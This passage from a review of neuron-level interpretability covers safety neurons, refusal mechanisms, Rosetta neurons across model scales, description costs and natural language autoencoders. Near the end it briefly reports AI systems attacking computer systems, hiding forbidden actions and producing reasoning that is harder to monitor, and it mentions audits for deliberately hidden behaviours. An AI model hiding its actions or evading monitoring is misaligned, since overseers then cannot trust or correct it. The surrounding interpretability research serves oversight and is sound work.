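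All 20 neurons could also have kept the same weights. If tuning changed the attention layers or the MLPs in earlier layers, these neurons would receive slightly different inputs and their activations would shift. Every top token in a comparison like Davies's would then be the same, even though the list of leading neurons had changed.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how much each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B affected the model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. For one group of heads in later layers, the effects in the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.96, and nine of the top ten heads were the same. For a group in earlier layers, the correlation was 0.68, and seven of the top ten were the same. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116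 compared with 0.051), so tuning mostly strengthened heads that already affected agreement.

Changes in overall activation size can also make a fixed threshold unreliable. *H-Neurons* (2025) trained classifiers to predict a tuned model's false statements from the activations of a few neurons, then applied the classifiers to the base model. The neurons had similar activation patterns there, but tuning had shifted the general level of activations, so the classifiers' cutoffs no longer worked reliably. The paper therefore tested whether the classifiers still ranked false statements above true ones, which doesn't depend on a cutoff.

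Few studies track individual neurons by index and test what they do in both the base and tuned models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this for backup neurons, which take over part of a function when researchers disable other neurons. In several pairs of models, neurons that served as backups in the tuned version also did so in the base version, usually with smaller effects. For example, neuron 8,773 in layer 31 of one model scored 1.65 in the base version and 3.00 in the tuned version. Two others, neuron 2,738 in layer 19 and neuron 4,049 in layer 21, were also backups in both versions, but they worked clearly against the verdict in the tuned model and leaned only weakly either way in the base model. These neurons were chosen for their behaviour in the tuned model, so they don't show how often neurons in general keep their roles.

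Someone using Choi and colleagues' database to study the Llama base model can therefore reasonably expect that descriptions written for the chat model will often apply. It is riskier to assume that the same neurons matter most for a given task, or that an activation of a given size is equally unusual in both models. Scoring the existing descriptions against the base model's activations on the same excerpts would test more directly whether the descriptions apply.

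### Safety training as an example

Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful replies, such as by declining dangerous requests. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for this behaviour in Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first tuned each base model on ordinary conversations. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it on pairs of replies in which people had marked one as less harmful.

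To find the neurons that safety training had affected most, the researchers ran the models from before and after this second step on the same text. Each neuron's change score was the root mean square of the difference between its two activations over the tokens of the reply:

change score = √( average of (a_before − a_after)² )

They took the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. To test whether these neurons mattered, they copied activations from one model to the other while it wrote:

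1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the earlier model on the same text, with those activations in place of its own.
3. Add the token that the earlier model predicts to the text, and repeat.

This works only because neuron indices match across the two models, so each neuron's activation can be copied into the neuron with the same index in the other model. A separate model then scored how harmful the replies were, with lower scores being safer. The table gives the scores on two collections of harmful requests, and its last column shows how much of the improvement from safety training the copied activations reproduced.

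| Model and test | Before safety training | With copied activations | After safety training | Improvement restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama2-7B, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
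| Gemma-7B, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained model restored over 90% of its performance. For Gemma on BeaverTails, that figure holds only as a ratio of final scores (−12.6 with the copied activations, −13.6 for the safety-trained model). Gemma already scored −8.2 before safety training, so the copied activations restored only 81% of the improvement. The effect is still large on both tests, and the copied activations barely affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text. They also made the original base models' replies much safer.

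Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect, which shows that the relevant changes are concentrated in a minority of neurons. But the researchers had selected the 20,000 neurons because their activations changed most, so copying the activations of random neurons would usually alter the model less. A stricter control would use neurons whose activations had changed by a similar amount for some other reason.

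When the researchers also trained models to be more helpful, the neurons most affected overlapped heavily with the safety neurons, with about 15,000 in both groups. Copying the safety-trained model's activations for these shared neurons into a helpfulness-trained Llama2 lowered its harm score by 12.9 but also its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off. The two kinds of training seem to require different activations from many of the same neurons, which could help explain why making a model safer can make it less helpful.

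Vocabulary projections revealed little about the neurons' role in safety. Among the top safety neurons in Llama2, one promoted words related to food, another conjunctions and another closing brackets. A database might describe these neurons correctly without indicating that safety training had changed them more than most. But a classifier given the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt predicted whether the reply would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4% on four collections of requests it had not been trained on.

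The researchers also repeated the training with five random seeds, and the resulting lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This is much more than Zhang and colleagues found, partly because the training kept the original weights fixed and learned only a multiplier for each neuron's activation. Each neuron therefore kept its input and output directions, and the researchers assumed without testing that neuron indices kept their meaning. Developers usually adjust all the weights of a chat model, and Chen and colleagues say the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown.

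### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

A base model might answer a dangerous request because it doesn't detect the danger, or because detecting it doesn't lead to a refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied the whole output of each MLP and attention layer, so their results concern groups of thousands of neurons.

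Simple classifiers trained on the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve them. The information was easiest to read from attention outputs, especially in early layers.

For refusal, the researchers chose one set of tokens typical of refusals and another typical of compliance. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each layer's output and computed

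refusal score = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where z_r and z_c are the scores of the refusal and compliance tokens. The amount of refusal that a layer "writes" is the resulting change in this score. Suppose an MLP raises the score from −1 to 2 on harmful prompts and from −3 to −2.5 on harmless ones. It writes 3 units of refusal in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its harm-selective writing is 2.5.

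Post-training increased the MLPs' total harm-selective writing in all 18 pairs, but increased the attention layers' in only 12. The MLPs' writing also became more specific to the refusal tokens. Before post-training, the MLPs wrote 1.10 times as much towards these tokens as towards comparable sets of unrelated tokens, and afterwards 4.20 times as much. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in tuned models.

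Part of this difference could come from the prompts, because the tuned models received the chat template and the base models did not. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions the same input and measured at the same position, MLP writing still increased in all six pairs they tested, though its distribution across layers varied. Like vocabulary projection, the method is weak in early layers, so it may miss what those layers contribute to a refusal.

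In six Qwen models that reason before answering, the MLPs wrote little refusal at the points sampled within the reasoning, even though the classifiers could still detect that the request was harmful. The amount of refusal they wrote then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the position just before the first word of the answer. A neuron may contribute to this jump at only one token in a reply of several thousand, so averaging its activation over the whole reply would hide most of its effect.

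## How neuron-level explanation changes with model size

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Model size could affect how interpretable neurons are, how much work it takes to describe them all, and whether people can use the descriptions to explain what a model does. These needn't change in the same direction. A larger model could have more neurons with clear meanings and still be harder to explain, because each answer could also involve more neurons.

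In 2023, Bills and colleagues reported that their method worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers were harder to explain. But a simulation score also depends on the explainer and the simulator, so this result couldn't show whether the neurons themselves are less interpretable in larger models.

### Matching neurons across models

Neurons can also be compared without descriptions. A Rosetta neuron is one whose activation pattern recurs in an independently trained model. Such models share no numbering, so if each has a neuron that is active on the same words, the pattern probably comes from the text they learned from and not from an accident of training. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted these neurons in Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion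 parameters. They compared two models of similar size at a time:

1. Run about 10 million tokens of the same text through both models.
2. Divide the text only where both tokenizers do, and average each neuron's activations within each piece. If one model splits "baseball" into "base" and "ball" and the other doesn't, the piece is the whole word.
3. Compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
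4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

Suppose each model has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A1 and B1 are a Rosetta pair, and so are A3 and B3. A2 has no partner, because its closest match is B1, which matches A1 better. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so A3 and B3 count as a pair with a correlation of only 0.4, while A2 and B2 don't, even though their correlation is 0.5.

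Few matches arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled the text positions in one model, so that the correlations compared activations on different words, only about 20 to 100 matched pairs remained. The method may miss some real matches in gated models such as Qwen2.5. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so two neurons with the same function could have a correlation of −0.9. If the method compares the full activations, it would treat such a pair as a very poor match.

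### More Rosetta neurons, but a smaller share

The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law:

number of Rosetta neurons = c × N^α

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c and α are constants fitted to the data. In every comparison, α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows what this range implies for a model with ten times as many neurons.

| Exponent α | Rosetta neurons | Share of all neurons, relative to the smaller model |
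|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The fits were very close (R² of about 0.99), but each curve had only three to six points. A separate experiment with Pythia models gives better evidence that size itself is responsible. Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs of the same model at each of five sizes, with every run using the same amount of text.

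| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent was 0.68. Before training, the same models had between 51 and 143 matches, with no clear relation to size. If the trend continued to a model with as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its neurons would be Rosetta neurons.

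### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a mathematical model based on superposition. They rank features by how much each one helps to reduce the network's prediction loss, and assume that the importance w of the feature with rank r falls as

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1.

Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else that affects the neuron. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The model treats training as maximising

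Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature has diminishing returns. Raising its score from 0 to 1 helps as much as raising it from 9 to 19.

At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any. That value is w_r / (1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must fall with rank as fast as importance does. This gives

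s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows roughly as N^(1/β). A feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its score reaches a fixed threshold, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

For example, if β = 2 and the threshold is 3, doubling the cutoff from 100 to 200 requires about four times as many neurons.

| Feature's rank | Isolation score, cutoff at 100 | Isolation score, cutoff at 200 |
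|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The larger network has 100 Rosetta neurons and the smaller one has 50, but they make up half as large a fraction of the larger network's neurons. Features that were already well isolated become much cleaner in the larger network, while the many features beyond the cutoff still share neurons.

The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Since β can be chosen to fit the exponents, the power law alone is weak evidence for this explanation. The model also assumes that networks of every size represent more features than they have neurons. The model's second prediction, that Rosetta neurons become more selective as networks grow while other neurons don't, is a better test.

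### Selectivity and the JavaScript neuron

To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary projection, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. In Pythia, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. Other language model families showed the same trend. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had a single theme. As model size increased, the share of neurons with a single theme rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

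The researchers acknowledge that both measures are only proxies for a neuron having a single meaning. A few extreme neurons can also dominate the average kurtosis. If ten neurons in a hundred have a kurtosis of 95 and the rest have zero, the average is 9.5. The results therefore support a growing gap between the two groups, but don't show how many neurons in either group have a single meaning.

The texts that most activated Rosetta neurons also became more specialised as model size increased, with more code and mathematics and less general prose. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript. The researchers used it to search a collection of functions in several programming languages, about 58,000 of them in JavaScript. They selected the functions that activated the neuron most, up to a total of 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. They then trained GPT-2 further on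 the selected code and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript code, where lower is better.

| Selection method | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Another neuron active on JavaScript | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| The Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The other neuron was also active on JavaScript in the text used for matching, but it responded to web programming more broadly. This is a clear case of a neuron whose description works as a practical test on new text, but it is one chosen example and doesn't show that Rosetta neurons are usually this precise.

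Dravid and colleagues did not study any chat models, and they leave the effect of post-training for future work. Many Rosetta neurons plausibly keep their meanings in chat models, since there is evidence that post-training mostly preserves the ranking of neurons.

### Studies of models above 30 billion parameters

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a much more optimistic account. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron polarities in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. The most generous figure from OpenAI's 2023 neuron description project, which Cammarata also worked on, was about 1.7%.

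Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from meanings that developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If this account is right, superposition is the wrong explanation for many neurons with several triggers.

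The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. Someone who saw only "diy" and "do it yourself" would probably count one, while someone who also saw "iy" in unrelated words might count two. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the result changes with how one treats weak activations. The estimate also doesn't directly contradict the low kurtosis that Dravid and colleagues found in most neurons, because a neuron can have one recognisable trigger and still affect a wide range of tokens.

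Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings is understood.

In November, a more technical study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons caused them and which neurons they affected. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

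They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge with the description distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Where activations were strong, replacing them with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
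- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are strong for a neuron's most extreme activations, but they are weaker evidence of how well a description would work as a search tool. If a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active, then in 1,000 passages the judge would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 50. Random text also contains few near misses, such as a sentence about Denver for a neuron that responds to the word "Colorado".

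### A smaller fraction of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter much for any one token. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the strongest 320 of these (7.8%) and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this holds across sizes. The pseudonymous study covers 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters and measures how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table shows the results for models without separate experts.

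| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 600 million and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token still rose about 20-fold.

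Part of this rise may come from the measure. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase. The limit is 0.087 for a starting loss of 3 and 0.058 for a starting loss of 2. The rise might be smaller with a fixed absolute limit.

inneratom-ai also questions how far the results for mixture-of-experts models apply to other designs. In two such models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made them look almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity there came from the sorting. The study has not yet repeated this check on the model from Goodfire. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result could differ.

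### The cost of describing every neuron

Describing both polarities of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost about $0.046. The table extends that price to the two larger Llama 3.1 models, on the assumption that the cost of collecting exemplars grows in proportion to a model's parameter count and the size of the exemplar files in proportion to its neuron count.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
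| Layers × neurons per layer | 32 × 14,336 | 80 × 28,672 | 126 × 53,248 |
| Neurons | 458,752 | 2,293,760 | 6,709,248 |
| Writing and scoring descriptions | $21,100 | $105,500 | $309,000 |
| Collecting exemplars | $230 | $2,000 | $11,600 |
| Exemplar files | 0.4 terabytes | 2.1 terabytes | 6.2 terabytes |

The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 15 times as many neurons, because each of its neurons has longer weight vectors. The cost of describing neurons therefore grows more slowly than the parameter count. A large laboratory or a well-funded research group could afford to describe all the neurons in even the 405B model. An expert spending 3.6 minutes on each polarity would need about 800,000 hours to describe them.

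The estimate assumes 2024 prices, 25 candidate descriptions per polarity and the same amount of text, and that the existing simulator would work. The Llama 3.1 models share a tokenizer, so the simulator could process the same text, but it was trained on neurons in the 8B model. An 8-billion-parameter simulator may miss some patterns that a much larger model has learned. If larger models have more specialised neurons, as Dravid and colleagues found, researchers may also need more text to find enough examples of rare triggers.

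Mixture-of-experts models would take even more work to explain. If a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert processes only about 3% of the text, so collecting as many activations for each neuron as in an ordinary model would take about 32 times as much text. The neurons in every expert also need descriptions, even though only a few experts process any one token.

Testing what every neuron does takes more compute than describing when it is active, but the *Neuron Persona Library* shows that such a test is feasible for an 8-billion-parameter chat model. It tests all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by adding each neuron's output vector to the residual stream and asking the model "Who are you?", then repeating the question with the vector subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. One neuron in layer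 7, for example, led it to answer that it was a smallpox virus.

The added vectors were up to 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, far more than one neuron would normally contribute, and no person has checked the labels that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the replies. The library is therefore better evidence of how much computation the test takes than of what the neurons ordinarily do. The same test on Llama 3.1 405B would require about 15 times as many replies, each needing about 50 times as much computation, or roughly 750 times as much in total.

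### What a person can read

A complete database of neuron descriptions would not by itself explain an answer. For the one-word answer to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, attribution selected 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take about 43 minutes. If each token in a 300-token reply had a circuit of the same size, reading the roughly 77,000 descriptions would take more than 200 hours.

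Neurons that recur from one token to the next would reduce this, and automatic grouping like ADAG's reduces it much further, but each grouping or label adds another step that can be wrong. The 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs at each token aren't directly comparable with the 257, because they have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text, while the 257 only have to support one answer. Still, the larger count suggests that a fuller account of a large model's behaviour would be far too long for a person to read neuron by neuron.

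AI agents can read much more than people can, and Cammarata expects them to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. Someone would then have to check the agents' conclusions, which is easier if each one comes with a prediction that an experiment can test.

### Translating whole activations into text

Another option is to skip the individual units and translate a whole internal vector into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both begin as copies of the model under study:

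1. The verbalizer receives a residual stream vector h in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ that should match h.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|². The method resembles the explainer and simulator, but it applies to a whole vector and trains both parts together. The measure of success is

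fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average vector. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries of the preceding text, which gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in its use of language. Further training raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

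In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete a rhyming couplet. At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's residual stream. This steering worked only about half the time, leading the model to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

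The method also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

The main advantage for a reader is that the length of a description doesn't depend on the number of neurons. But the descriptions can contain false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes are usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. The descriptions also leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, and even a small part of a vector can strongly affect a particular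 answer.

An NLA describes what a vector contains at one layer but does not identify which neurons produced those contents. It also has to be trained for each model, and its verbalizer is as large as the model it describes. Reading a neuron's activation requires no such training, and the measurement is exact even when the neuron's description is wrong.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

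One argument for the change is that investigators urgently need to know why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have made faster progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

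This is a judgement about what will be useful soon. It doesn't show that neurons are uninterpretable, and two posts from Anthropic's own fellowship programme had argued the opposite ten days earlier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, not only at what activates them. They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which uses average gradients to find the concepts that an intermediate layer represents (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

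Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron L28/N2760− in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts seem unrelated, and the neuron's description in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John, but the neuron contributes the same thing in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is not the share of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can still add different concepts on different occasions.

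*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons could be useful for practical safety work. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the same neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. This comparison requires only the two sets of weights and their shared neuron indices, whereas an NLA would first have to be trained, or at least checked, on the changed model.
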